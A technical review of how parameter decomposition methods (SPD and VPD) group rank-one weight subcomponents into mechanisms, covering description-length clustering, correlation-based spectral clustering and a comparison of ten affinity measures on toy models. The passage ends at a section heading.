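# Grouping rank-one subcomponents into whole mechanisms in parameter decomposition

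## June 2025: SPD splits weights into rank-one pieces and leaves the grouping open

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for explaining how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The learned computation is stored in the network's weights, large matrices of numbers that multiply the signals passing from layer to layer. These matrices don't show where one part of the computation ends and another begins, and dividing the network by neuron works poorly because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of parts such that the network needs only a few of them on any given input. Each part is a candidate *mechanism*, a piece of the learned computation that the network uses as a unit.

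Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and set three requirements for the parts, which they call parameter components. The components must add up to the original weights (faithfulness). Any one input should require as few components as possible (minimality). Each component should involve few weight matrices and have low rank (simplicity). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so it responds to one direction of its input and produces one direction of output. A component can still span several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, the weights responsible may lie in several layers, and ideally a single component would contain all of them.

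Ablating a component means removing it from the weights, wholly or partly. A component counts as unnecessary on an input only if the output is preserved under every such ablation, in any combination with the other unnecessary components. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample to show why a weaker test would fail. Their decomposition consists of expert networks unrelated to the target network's internals, plus one component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the experts. The components sum to the target's weights, and one expert is enough on each input, yet the decomposition reveals nothing about the target. Testing partial ablations rules it out, because switching the leftover component half on would ruin the output.

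### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), needed a lot of memory and compute because every component was the size of the whole network. For a toy network with 100 mechanisms, they trained 130 components, each as large as all the weights under study. APD also estimated each component's importance from gradients, which often predict the effect of removing a component poorly, and kept only the *k* highest-scoring components for a second pass through the network. Results depended heavily on *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a realistic model.

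Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) removes both problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Here V_c is the direction subcomponent c reads from, and U_c is the direction it writes to. A rank-one piece of a 50-by-1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to store, while a full matrix of that shape takes 50,000. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank, which matters for networks that fit many computations into few dimensions.

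In place of gradients, SPD learns a *causal importance* g_c(x) for every subcomponent c and input x. This is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the subcomponent resists ablation on that input. A very small neural network, one per subcomponent, produces the score from a single number: how strongly the incoming signal points along V_c. Training then tests the score by random ablation. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

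m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

so that the mask falls somewhere between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. At importance 0 it may take any strength from nothing to full, and at 0.95 it may lose up to five percent.

SPD uses four loss terms. The first penalizes differences between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights. The second and third penalize differences between the masked network's output and the original output, with every matrix masked at once in the second and one matrix masked at a time in the third. These three terms alone would allow the useless solution of giving every subcomponent an importance of 1, so the fourth penalizes importance by summing |g_c|^p over all subcomponents. A subcomponent's score then stays high only where ablating it would damage the output.

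After training, the scores form a table with one row per input and one column per subcomponent. Two subcomponents co-activate when their columns are high on the same rows, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose joining subcomponents into full parameter components on that basis. SPD needs this extra step because it has no simplicity loss and instead restricts every subcomponent to rank one and a single matrix, which splits any mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several matrices. The penalty also counts subcomponents rather than mechanisms, so it is larger for a mechanism spread over two layers than for the same mechanism in one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this bias toward single layers. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, the announcement from Goodfire, where the three now work, lists the missing clustering step first among the reasons why SPD is not a complete solution.

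### Grouping by eye in the toy models

The SPD paper contains no clustering algorithm. It studies small networks whose mechanisms were known or predictable, and identifies the groups by eye from plots of the scores.

The simplest case, a toy model of superposition, needs no grouping. The network receives five input features, few of them active at a time, compresses them into two dimensions and reconstructs them. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a constant offset. The two-dimensional space has to hold five directions, one per column of W. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. The network uses a column only when its feature is present, so the natural mechanisms are the five columns, each a rank-one matrix. A standard factorization such as singular value decomposition cannot find them, because it yields at most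 two pieces for a rank-two matrix. SPD started with 20 subcomponents, shrank 15 to almost nothing and matched the other five to the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and an average length 0.993 times the true length. APD had also found the directions, but shortened the columns to about 0.89 times their true length.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix between compression and reconstruction. Because the identity passes every input through unchanged, it ought to count as one mechanism of rank two. APD failed on this model, but SPD found seven subcomponents of non-negligible size: five for the columns of W, as before, and two that sum to the identity. Those two are important on almost every input, whichever feature is present, so the grouping is five single subcomponents and one pair. A finer set, say one subcomponent per feature, would not have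 made the description sparser because it would no longer sum to the identity.

A larger block appears in the model of compressed computation. This network takes 100 features x_i and must output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each, with only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions. An input matrix carries the features to the neurons, and an output matrix carries the results back. To see the groups, Bushnaq and colleagues fed in one feature at a time, at strength 0.75, and plotted every subcomponent's importance. The input matrix split into 100 subcomponents, each important for exactly one feature. The output matrix split into 50, and a single active feature made many of them important. They concluded that these 50 "appear" to belong to one rank-50 component comprising the entire output matrix.

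That hedge matters because the true grouping of the output matrix was not known beforehand. The researchers had considered two possibilities, one output mechanism per feature or a single shared one, and the earlier APD paper reported the first. The SPD paper attributes that result to a badly chosen *k*. It argues for a single shared mechanism on the grounds that SPD's pieces reproduce each neuron's contribution more closely, shrink less and do not mix in secondary features as some APD components did. These are reasonable grounds, but the "ground truth" for this matrix rests partly on SPD's own output, unlike the ground truth for the superposition models.

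Two deeper networks do the same task with the neurons spread over several layers. With two layers of 25 neurons, the input matrices yield 100 components, one per feature, each with weights in both layers. The output matrices yield 50 subcomponents that are important together for every feature, so they form one rank-50 component across both layers. With three layers of 17 neurons and 102 features, the input matrices yield 102 components, each spanning all three layers, and the output matrices yield one component of rank 51. The correct grouping therefore also joins input subcomponents from different layers, whereas each input component in the one-layer model was a single subcomponent.

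These cross-layer results are also the least stable. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they vary with the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values, but give no success rate. The superposition result held across seeds. When a clustering algorithm produces a wrong grouping on the deeper models, the cause may therefore be a bad decomposition rather than the algorithm.

### Why single pieces of a large component are arbitrary

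The 50 pieces of the output matrix look like noise. Each lines up a little with many features and with none in particular. This is expected, and the two-by-two identity shows why. One way to write it as two rank-one matrices is

[1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates rows. Another is

[½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½].

Both sums equal the identity, and rotating the two directions gives infinitely many more sums that do. In general, if the columns of U and V are the vectors of k subcomponents, then UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible k-by-k matrix R, so each R gives k rank-one pieces with the same total.

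SPD's losses are the same for all these sets when all k pieces are fully important on every input. Every mask is then 1, so only the sum of the pieces enters the network. The faithfulness term also depends only on the sum, and the penalty is the same for any k pieces with importance 1. Each of the 50 pieces is therefore an arbitrary result of the training run. In contrast, each of the 100 pieces of the input matrix has to stay on for its own feature and be removable for the others, which fixes its direction. Grouping therefore shortens the list of parts and also makes high-rank components interpretable, since their pieces have no meaning individually.

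Co-activation can reveal such a block only if the importance scores are right, and a poorly chosen importance penalty can make them wrong. The SPD paper compares five penalty strengths on the compressed-computation model. When the penalty is too weak, several input subcomponents respond to the same feature. When it is too strong, the rank-50 output component splits into roughly one subcomponent per feature, importance scores drop far below 1, and reconstruction gets worse. Grouping by co-activation at that setting would produce close to 100 separate mechanisms instead of the single block.

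Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, in *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, later attributed this splitting to a "math bug". The function SPD used to produce its scores should have stopped at zero, but it had a slight slope below zero so that inactive subcomponents would still receive a training signal. As a result, some masks went negative, and the network ran with a small amount of a subcomponent subtracted. The SPD paper had described and defended this choice, so the error was in the design, not the code. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the post announces, supports this explanation. It kept the training signal but held the masks at zero or above, and reports that the splitting "largely disappears", though it does not say how much remains.

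### The grouping that the authors asked for

For networks without a known answer, Bushnaq and colleagues called for a clustering that combines two coding schemes from the appendix of the APD paper. The schemes come from the principle of minimum description length (MDL), under which the best description of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits. Here, the description must specify which components the network used on an input, and how strongly.

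Suppose there are C components and each component's strength takes α bits to record. A *dense* code records the strength of every component, which takes Cα bits per input. A *sparse* code records only the active components, using α bits for each one's strength and log₂ C bits for an index that identifies it. With 1,024 components, 8 bits per strength and 10 active components, the dense code takes 8,192 bits and the sparse code takes 180.

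The sparse code wastes bits on pieces that always appear together, because it names each of them separately. Two such pieces cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits, or 36 in the example. Merged into one component they share an index and cost log₂ C + 2α, or 26. This mixed scheme is sparse between components and dense within them. For a whole input, Braun and colleagues arrive at

description length = Σ over active components of (α × total rank + log₂ C),

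where the total rank adds up a component's ranks over all its matrices. A block of 50 pieces that are always on costs 900 bits piece by piece and 410 as one component.

When only one of two merged pieces is active, the code must still record a strength for the other. Merging therefore saves log₂ C bits on each input where both pieces are active and adds α bits on each input where only one is. Two rank-one pieces should merge if the number of inputs that activate both, times log₂ C, exceeds the number that activate only one, times α. This means α controls how coarse the grouping is. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component stays at rank one. The theory gives no rule for choosing α between these extremes.

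Much of the argument depends on the rank factor in the formula, which is also the argument's least secure step. The factor assumes that describing a rank-50 component takes 50 strengths, although one number would be enough to record whether the component is on. But if every active component added the same length to the description whatever its rank, the shortest description would always be a single component containing the whole network. The APD paper used the formula to motivate training losses. Turning it into a procedure that groups finished subcomponents was left for later work, and the first explicit algorithm, in 2026, starts from this formula.

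Bushnaq and colleagues also mention that less clustering would be needed if each subcomponent spanned all the layers, with rank one in each matrix. The weights that serve one feature in the two-layer toy model could then come out as a single piece. APD provides some evidence for this. When Braun and colleagues limited its components to rank one per layer on that model, components no longer combined the computations of two features, and single features were almost never spread over several components. High-rank mechanisms would still need clustering. The shared output component has rank 25 in each of its two layers, so it would still be split into at least 25 pieces.

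## Spring 2026: clustering by shortest description

The first explicit clustering algorithm came with SPD's successor, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text. Although the model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, nobody knew its mechanisms in advance, and its decomposition has far too many pieces to group by eye. Their clustering method turns the APD paper's description-length argument into a procedure.

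### Adversarial ablations and a larger network

SPD's random masks rarely come close to the most damaging ablation that the scores permit, so VPD adds a second kind of mask. To make it, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the numbers r_c in the mask formula in the direction that most increases the output error. The masks still cannot fall below g_c, so the optimizer can vary only what the scores mark as wholly or partly unimportant. If it finds a damaging combination, training has to correct the scores or the subcomponents. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the search as a stress test of both.

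Two other changes affect the subcomponents available for clustering. VPD replaces SPD's tiny scoring networks with one large network that receives the signals entering all the weight matrices and scores every subcomponent at every token position. VPD also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use, so one subcomponent that is important half the time is penalized more than two combined that are each important a quarter of the time. Without this penalty, two unrelated mechanisms can share a subcomponent whenever their sum still has rank one, and Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this in some decompositions. A shared subcomponent is a problem for clustering, which puts each subcomponent in exactly one group.

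Bushnaq and colleagues left out the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors and decomposed the remaining 28 million parameters. These form 24 matrices, six per layer. Four are for attention, which moves information between token positions, and two are for the feed-forward computation at each position. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million, and about 205 were important at a typical token position. Runs that started with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents all ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 in use, so the number in use does not simply reflect the number supplied. These runs used a somewhat different count.

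The scores are still imperfect. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage from adversarial masks as the KL divergence between the ablated and original outputs, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search but 40.2 after 320. Some subcomponents with low scores therefore have large effects on the output in particular combinations, and these errors carry over to any clustering based on the scores.

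### What a grouping costs

The algorithm first sets every causal importance score above 0.01 to 1 and all others to 0. This threshold is so low that a subcomponent with a score of 0.02 counts as much as one with a score of 1. Other results in the same paper suggest that such small scores mean little. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with scores above 0.1, the model's prediction error was 2.95, compared with 2.94 when they kept every subcomponent with a nonzero score. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, later found that the 0.01 threshold also recovers known toy mechanisms less well than 0.1.

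A group of subcomponents counts as important at a token position if any of its members is. Bushnaq and colleagues call this rule "somewhat conservative". When no member is important, all of them can be ablated in any combination, so their sum can be ablated too. But a group can be unimportant even when its members are important. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing either one alone changes the output, so both are important, but removing both or scaling them down by the same factor changes nothing, so the merged component would be unimportant. The rule would still count it as important, so it can overstate how often a merged group is needed and make the description after merging look longer than it needs to be.

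With n subcomponents divided into k groups, the cost of the grouping is

L = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i),

where the sum runs over the groups. Here s_i is the number of token positions in the data at which group i is important. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to pick out one group among k. The rank r_i is the group's total rank over all its matrices, which the algorithm takes to be its number of subcomponents. The constant α sets the price of rank relative to the price of an index.

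Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two kinds of recipient. The first receives descriptions of a whole dataset. The sender can transmit the full list of groups once, which adds negligible length per input when there are many inputs, and then send only an index for each important group. The second receives a description of a single data point and has no list of groups, so the sender must transmit the matrices themselves, and the message grows with their total rank.

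A low total rank means a researcher has less machinery to inspect when explaining one output. Short indices mean that the same few groups recur across inputs, which should make it easier to combine separate explanations into one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, for both costs, they are assuming shorter descriptions are easier to understand.

This account also justifies the rank factor better than the APD coding schemes did, because rank now enters through the matrices that the second recipient needs instead of through a separate strength for every rank. Rank is still only an approximate measure of description length. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers to write down, and one from a 768-by-3,072 feed-forward matrix takes 3,840, but both count as rank one.

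### Merging pairs

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in a group of its own and merges two groups at a time. For each candidate pair it needs the change in total cost. Let s_ij be the co-activation count, the number of token positions at which groups i and j are both important. The merged group is important wherever at least one of them is, so its count is the union

u = s_i + s_j − s_ij.

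Let S be the sum of all the counts before the merge. The change in cost is then

ΔL = (S − s_i − s_j) log₂((k − 1)/k)
 + u log₂(k − 1) − (s_i + s_j) log₂ k
 + α [u (r_i + r_j) − s_i r_i − s_j r_j].

The first line is the saving on all the other groups, whose indices become slightly shorter because the list has one fewer entry. The second line is the change in the pair's own indices, and the third is the change in transmitted rank.

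The formula printed in the paper has s_ij, which Bushnaq and colleagues define as the co-activation count, where u appears here. Read literally, the printed version cannot be right, because the overlap is never larger than s_i or s_j, so no line could be positive and no merge could raise the cost. For given s_i and s_j, merging pairs that are never important together would save the most, and merging would continue until one group remained. The printed formula appears to contain a slip in notation, since the union follows directly from the "any member" rule and only the union yields the paper's condition on α.

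Adding the two ranks is a further approximation, because the true rank of a merged group can be lower. Pieces of the same matrix may overlap in the directions they use. In the toy model of superposition, the five columns of W together have rank two, but the algorithm would count five. This error also leads the algorithm to overestimate the description length after a merge.

At each step, the algorithm ranks all pairs from the lowest ΔL upward and draws one at random to merge, with probability proportional to e^(−γJ), where J is 0 for the best pair, 1 for the next, and so on. Bushnaq and colleagues do this instead of always merging the best pair because an early merge that looks good can block a better grouping later. The draw is nearly uniform when γ is near zero and almost always selects the best pair when γ is very large. At their setting of γ = 0.2, the best pair has an 18 percent chance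 of being drawn, and the best five together have 63 percent. Ten thousand subcomponents form about 50 million pairs, but 99 percent of draws fall within the best 23.

The algorithm merges groups until only one remains. It then returns the groups that existed when ΔL crossed from negative to positive, the point at which further merges stopped saving bits. Because the draws are random, ΔL could cross zero more than once. The paper's statement of contributions describes the rule as stopping at the minimum of the description length, which would settle such cases.

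### Choosing α

For a large k, log₂(k − 1) is almost equal to log₂ k. If the small change in every index is ignored, the cost of a merge simplifies to

ΔL ≈ −s_ij log₂ k + α [r_i (s_j − s_ij) + r_j (s_i − s_ij)].

Merging groups i and j saves one index each time both are important. Each time only group j is important, the description must also include group i's matrices, which adds α r_i to its length. Likewise, each time only group i is important, merging adds α r_j. For two rank-one subcomponents, this is the merging rule that follows from the APD coding schemes.

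Now suppose that both pieces have rank one and the same count s, and that a fraction c of each piece's appearances coincide with the other's. Then s_ij = cs, and the merge saves bits if

−cs log₂ k + 2α(1 − c)s < 0,

which gives Bushnaq and colleagues' condition:

α < [c/(1 − c)] · log₂(k)/2.

A researcher can use the condition in reverse by choosing how much co-activation a merge should require and solving for α. With k = 1,024, log₂ k is 10, so a threshold of 50 percent corresponds to α = 5, 90 percent to α = 45, and 10 percent to α of about 0.56. This makes α easier to interpret, but the researcher still has to choose the threshold.

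With k = 1,024 and α = 5, two rank-one pieces that are each important 1,000 times take 2,000 × (10 + 5) = 30,000 bits to describe separately. If they are important together 900 times, the merged group is important 1,100 times and needs 1,100 × (10 + 10) = 22,000 bits, so they should be merged. If they are important together only 100 times, the merged group is important 1,900 times and needs 38,000 bits, so they should stay separate.

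The result is different when one piece is much rarer than the other. Suppose a specialized piece is important 10 times, always together with a general piece that is important 1,000 times. Merging them saves 10 indices, or 100 bits, but adds 990α bits because the description then includes the specialized piece's matrix the 990 times when only the general piece is needed. Merging therefore shortens the description only if α is below about 0.1, so at α = 5 the two pieces stay separate. That is reasonable if the general piece counts as a mechanism in its own right, but it doesn't achieve the goal of grouping everything that one specialized behavior uses, if that is the goal. Even with a lower α, the general piece could not join several specialized groups, since each subcomponent belongs to only one group.

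High-rank groups are even harder to extend. If a single piece joins a group of rank 50, the description grows by 50α bits (250 bits at α = 5) each time only the new piece is important, and shrinks by 10 bits each time the piece and the group appear together. A large group can therefore gain only pieces that almost never appear without it.

These examples leave out the saving from shorter indices elsewhere, which is tiny per index but applies to every group in the data. Each merge saves about 1.44 bits times the average number of times a group is important, or roughly 1,440 bits if that average is 1,000. This doesn't change either result for the two equally common pieces. For the rare piece, it raises the limit on α from 0.1 to about 1.6, so the piece still stays apart at α = 5. But it can favor merging rare pieces that have nothing to do with each other. Merging two pieces that are important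 100 times each and never together would add 1,000 bits for the extra rank at α = 5, which is less than the 1,440 bits saved. This happens because the code gives every group an index of the same length, however rarely the group is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues' condition on α leaves out this saving, so it doesn't show the effect.

Very common pieces raise the opposite difficulty. In the model's second layer, one piece of the attention query matrix and one piece of the key matrix work together to direct attention to the preceding tokens. They are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions, so they must be important together at 96.5 percent or more. With 10,000 groups, merging them would save bits for any α up to about 360. This merge makes sense because the two pieces interact. However, the cost counts all joint appearances without subtracting those expected by chance, so merging two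 unrelated pieces that were important this often would also save bits.

### Rare use and weak agreement between runs

Bushnaq and colleagues clustered "only rarely" in their analyses because, they report, subcomponents "were usually interpretable even without clustering". For example, one subcomponent of an attention matrix is important on coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on the word "it". For the same reason, they did not prioritize tuning α or sweep it carefully, and they warn that the components they report "may not reflect the best possible grouping".

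The toy models gave reason to expect more trouble, because they had 50 output pieces that were meaningless individually. If most of the language model's pieces are meaningful by themselves, large blocks of individually meaningless pieces may be uncommon in it, though there may still be some. The automatic labels for its pieces include "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern" and "fires universally on most tokens", and pieces like these could plausibly belong to larger blocks.

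Comparing training runs gives some indirect evidence about the groups' quality. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds, keeping all other settings the same. For each object in one run, they found the most similar object in another run by cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. This average, the mean maximum cosine similarity, would be 1 if every object had an exact counterpart.

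| Objects compared | Mean maximum cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Rank-one pieces before training | 0.012 |
| Rank-one pieces after training | 0.283 |
| Clustered components | 0.318 |
| Write directions (U) after training | 0.481 |
| Read directions (V) after training | 0.516 |

Agreement is far above the starting level but far from complete. Rank-one pieces agree less than their directions do, partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Two pieces whose read and write directions each match at 0.53 have a similarity of only 0.28 as matrices.

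Clustering raises the figure by just 0.035. If much of the disagreement came from runs cutting the same blocks differently, correct grouping should have removed it, because a block's pieces add up to the same matrix however it is cut. The small gain suggests either that such blocks explain little of the disagreement or that the algorithm did not recover them. The gain is also hard to interpret because the comparison includes no untrained baseline for clustered components, and higher-rank matrices may not have the same chance level as rank-one pieces.

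Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same test on transcoders, which are substitute networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, agreed across seeds much better than VPD's directions did, scoring 0.806 for the single-layer type and 0.608 for the type that spans layers. Training them to reproduce the model's final output instead, as VPD does, lowered the scores to 0.439 and 0.347, slightly below those for VPD's directions.

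Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter, because they doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks may learn well because many different weight settings solve a task equally well. Similarly, there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network's computation. They want agreement across seeds but consider faithfulness more important. On this view, two runs can produce different groups without either being wrong, so disagreement between seeds is not enough to reject a clustering.

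## 2026: correlation graphs and a test of ten similarity measures

The MDL method groups subcomponents by how often they are important at the same position. These joint counts are one possible *affinity*, the measure of similarity that a clustering algorithm uses. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, uses correlations instead. Mayner compared ten affinities on the same decompositions, expecting one based on output gradients to beat co-activation.

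### Correlation and spectral clustering

The correlation method starts from the importance scores that SPD gives two subcomponents, a and b, on many inputs. Their Pearson correlation is

ρ_ab = mean[(g_a − ḡ_a)(g_b − ḡ_b)] / (σ_a σ_b),

where ḡ is a subcomponent's average score and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. The correlation is 1 when the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises.

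Unlike the MDL cost, correlation corrects for chance. Two unrelated pieces that are each important at 90 percent of positions will be important together at about 81 percent, but their correlation is zero. Correlation also needs no threshold. However, it ignores scale, so a score that varies between 0 and 0.05 can correlate perfectly with one that varies between 0 and 1.

The correction for chance can also hide the fact that two pieces work together. The query and key pieces that direct attention to preceding tokens in VPD's language model are both important almost everywhere. If their scores are treated as on or off, their correlation cannot exceed 0.24, because both are so rarely off. For two pieces that are fully important on every input, both standard deviations are zero and the correlation is undefined. Yet grouping matters most for blocks of such pieces. The correlation is also weak,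 about 0.1, between a rare specialized piece and a general piece a hundred times as common, even if the rare piece always appears with the general one.

The next step is to turn the correlations into a graph, with one node per subcomponent and a weighted edge between each pair, and to apply spectral clustering. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which uses this technique to group whole layers of language models, gives the standard recipe. Let S be the table of similarities, and let D be a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each node's edge weights. The algorithm computes the graph Laplacian, L = D − S. For any list f that assigns one number to each node,

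fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij S_ij (f_i − f_j)²,

which is small when strongly linked nodes receive similar numbers. Suppose four subcomponents form two pairs, with similarity 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Giving +1 to both members of one pair and −1 to both members of the other makes the expression 1.6. Splitting both pairs, so that each has one +1 and one −1, makes it 8.8.

The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this expression lowest. One of them gives every node the same number and so doesn't separate them, so the algorithm skips it and takes the next K. Each subcomponent then has K coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the points that lie close together. The procedure doesn't use the layer a subcomponent comes from, so a cluster can span several layers. The researcher has to choose K, much as they have to choose α in the MDL method.

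Negative correlations complicate the last steps. A negative S_ij makes the expression smaller when nodes i and j receive different numbers, and the Laplacian loses some properties that the method relies on. Kłopotek, Wierzchoń and colleagues study this problem for collections of text documents in *A Method for Handling Negative Similarities in Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering*. One simple remedy, replacing negative values with zero, discards the evidence that two subcomponents exclude each other. Another, taking absolute values, links subcomponents that the network never needs together.

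*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the method recovers the true structure of synthetic models with known circuits, including dependencies across layers. In small language models, it finds clusters that span several layers. The top-activating examples for these clusters suggest consistent linguistic functions, such as tracking salient entities or handling tense.

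The paper offers the language-model clusters as hypotheses for causal tests. This evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because pieces selected for matching scores tend to share their top examples anyway. Two pieces could both respond to past-tense verbs but use that information for unrelated purposes.

### Why output gradients were expected to win

Co-activation shows when the network needs two subcomponents but not what they do, so it cannot separate two unrelated mechanisms that always have the same trigger. An affinity based on gradients could, because it compares how small changes to the weights would affect the output. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses such local changes to decompose toy models and reports nearly perfect recovery of their subnetworks.

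Mayner's preferred affinity, Fisher cosine, takes its name from the Fisher information matrix F. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

KL divergence ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Here Δθ is a small change to the weights, and the divergence is between the outputs before and after it. Fisher cosine uses this output geometry to compare the directions in which two subcomponents push the predictions. Its foreseeable weaknesses are that mechanisms with separate triggers but the same effect on the output will look alike, and that the pieces of one high-rank mechanism will look different because they write in different directions.

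K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is an approximation to F that takes less compute and also accounts for the inputs to a weight matrix. The gradient with respect to the weights is δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ is the gradient at its output. As *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains, K-FAC approximates the weight matrix's part of F by combining two smaller matrices, one of input statistics and one of output-gradient statistics. A K-FAC affinity can therefore separate two subcomponents that affect the output similarly but respond to different inputs.

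The tangent-field affinity, another gradient-based measure, compares the first-order changes that two subcomponents would make to the network's function across inputs.

Mayner preregistered the predictions and decision rules before the main comparison. He predicted that Fisher would recover known mechanisms better than co-activation and at least as well as K-FAC. He set a minimum standard for the co-activation baseline so that Fisher could not score better merely because the baseline was broken. The hypothesis would count as refuted if a working baseline matched the known mechanisms and Fisher did not.

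### Results on the toy models

The main test used 20 published checkpoints, which are saved copies of finished decompositions. Fifteen were SPD decompositions of toy networks, five each for networks with one, two and three layers. The other five were VPD decompositions of a two-layer network. (Mayner's text wrongly expands VPD as "variational" instead of "adversarial".) Mayner derived the true groups from the networks' parameters and counted input pieces in different layers as one mechanism if they served the same feature.

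Two scores measure success. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a finished clustering with the true grouping. A perfect match scores 1 and chance scores 0. For the main ARI results, Mayner gave the clustering the correct number of groups. Pair AUC evaluates the affinity before any clustering. It is the probability that a pair of subcomponents from the same mechanism has a higher affinity than a pair from different mechanisms, so an affinity with no information scores 0.5.

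| Affinity | Mean ARI | Pair AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous co-activation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Binary co-activation, threshold 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Binary co-activation, threshold 0.01 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Tangent-field | 0.211 | 0.870 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.096 | 0.658 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Hellinger | −0.014 | 0.711 |
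| Direction-free control | −0.021 | 0.449 |

Continuous co-activation, which keeps the graded importance scores, recovered the groups almost perfectly, while Fisher did no better than chance. The difference between their scores was 1.004, with a 95 percent interval from 0.985 to 1.016. Fisher also scored 0.26 lower than K-FAC, so both predictions failed. The result held in all four families of networks, with co-activation scoring at least 0.97 and Fisher slightly below zero in each.

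K-FAC's high AUC is compatible with its low ARI because correct pairs are rare. In a two-layer network with 100 features and one input piece per feature in each layer, only 100 of the 19,900 pairs of input pieces are correct. If an affinity ranks a typical correct pair above 94 percent of the wrong pairs, nearly 1,200 wrong pairs still rank higher.

K-FAC also scored very differently on the two families, with 0.800 on the VPD checkpoints and an implied average of only about 0.06 on the SPD ones. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that standard K-FAC ignores correlations between layers, but this cannot be the main reason for the low SPD scores, because the VPD groups also join pieces from different layers. The VPD test covered only the grouping of input pieces, because Mayner excluded all ten VPD output matrices for failing a quality check. K-FAC may have scored well on the input pieces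 because it uses information about inputs that Fisher lacks.

The two binary versions are relevant to the MDL method, whose default threshold is 0.01. At that threshold, the mean ARI was 0.231 lower than with continuous scores, with a 95 percent interval for the loss of zero to 0.677. Mayner computed the interval by resampling network families and checkpoints, so its width suggests that the low threshold lowered ARI substantially in some of them and not at all in others.

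The loss also depended on the number of clusters. When Mayner varied that number, the average loss shrank to 0.067, and the 0.01 version beat the continuous one at 46.5 percent of settings. These results are a good reason to try 0.1 in the MDL method, which would need no other change, but they don't show that 0.01 is generally worse.

Even continuous co-activation depends on choosing a suitable number of clusters, and nobody knows the correct number for a language model. Over the same range of settings, it beat Fisher 99.6 percent of the time, but its average lead fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Since Fisher did no better than the shuffled control over that range, co-activation's ARI must have fallen by about half.

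The toy networks also suit co-activation unusually well. The test isn't circular, because Mayner took the labels from the parameters rather than the scores. But the networks' features switch on separately, so knowing when a piece is needed is almost enough to identify its mechanism. The networks contain few cases where different mechanisms are needed on the same inputs, which is the situation that motivated the Fisher hypothesis.

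### Planted decompositions reverse the order

Mayner also built 27 decompositions with known groups, each with 64 learned components. On these, Fisher reached an ARI of 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31, while both versions of co-activation scored at chance. The importance scores carried no usable signal, because binary co-activation had a pair AUC of 0.47, below the preregistered minimum of 0.60. Mayner therefore treats the result as a diagnostic specific to this construction, not as evidence that Fisher and K-FAC beat a working baseline. It does show that gradients can contain information about the groups even when the learned scores do not.

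A separate set of constructed cases varied how often mechanisms were triggered together and how similar their effects on the output were. When the triggers were independent and the effects pointed in the same direction, binary co-activation beat Fisher by 0.48. Its lead fell to 0.22 when the triggers had a correlation of 0.5. Across all the cases, Fisher led by 0.16 on average, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.34. So the better affinity depends on whether a network's mechanisms differ more in when they act or in what they do, and the toy checkpoints represent only one combination of these differences.

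### The 67-million-parameter language model

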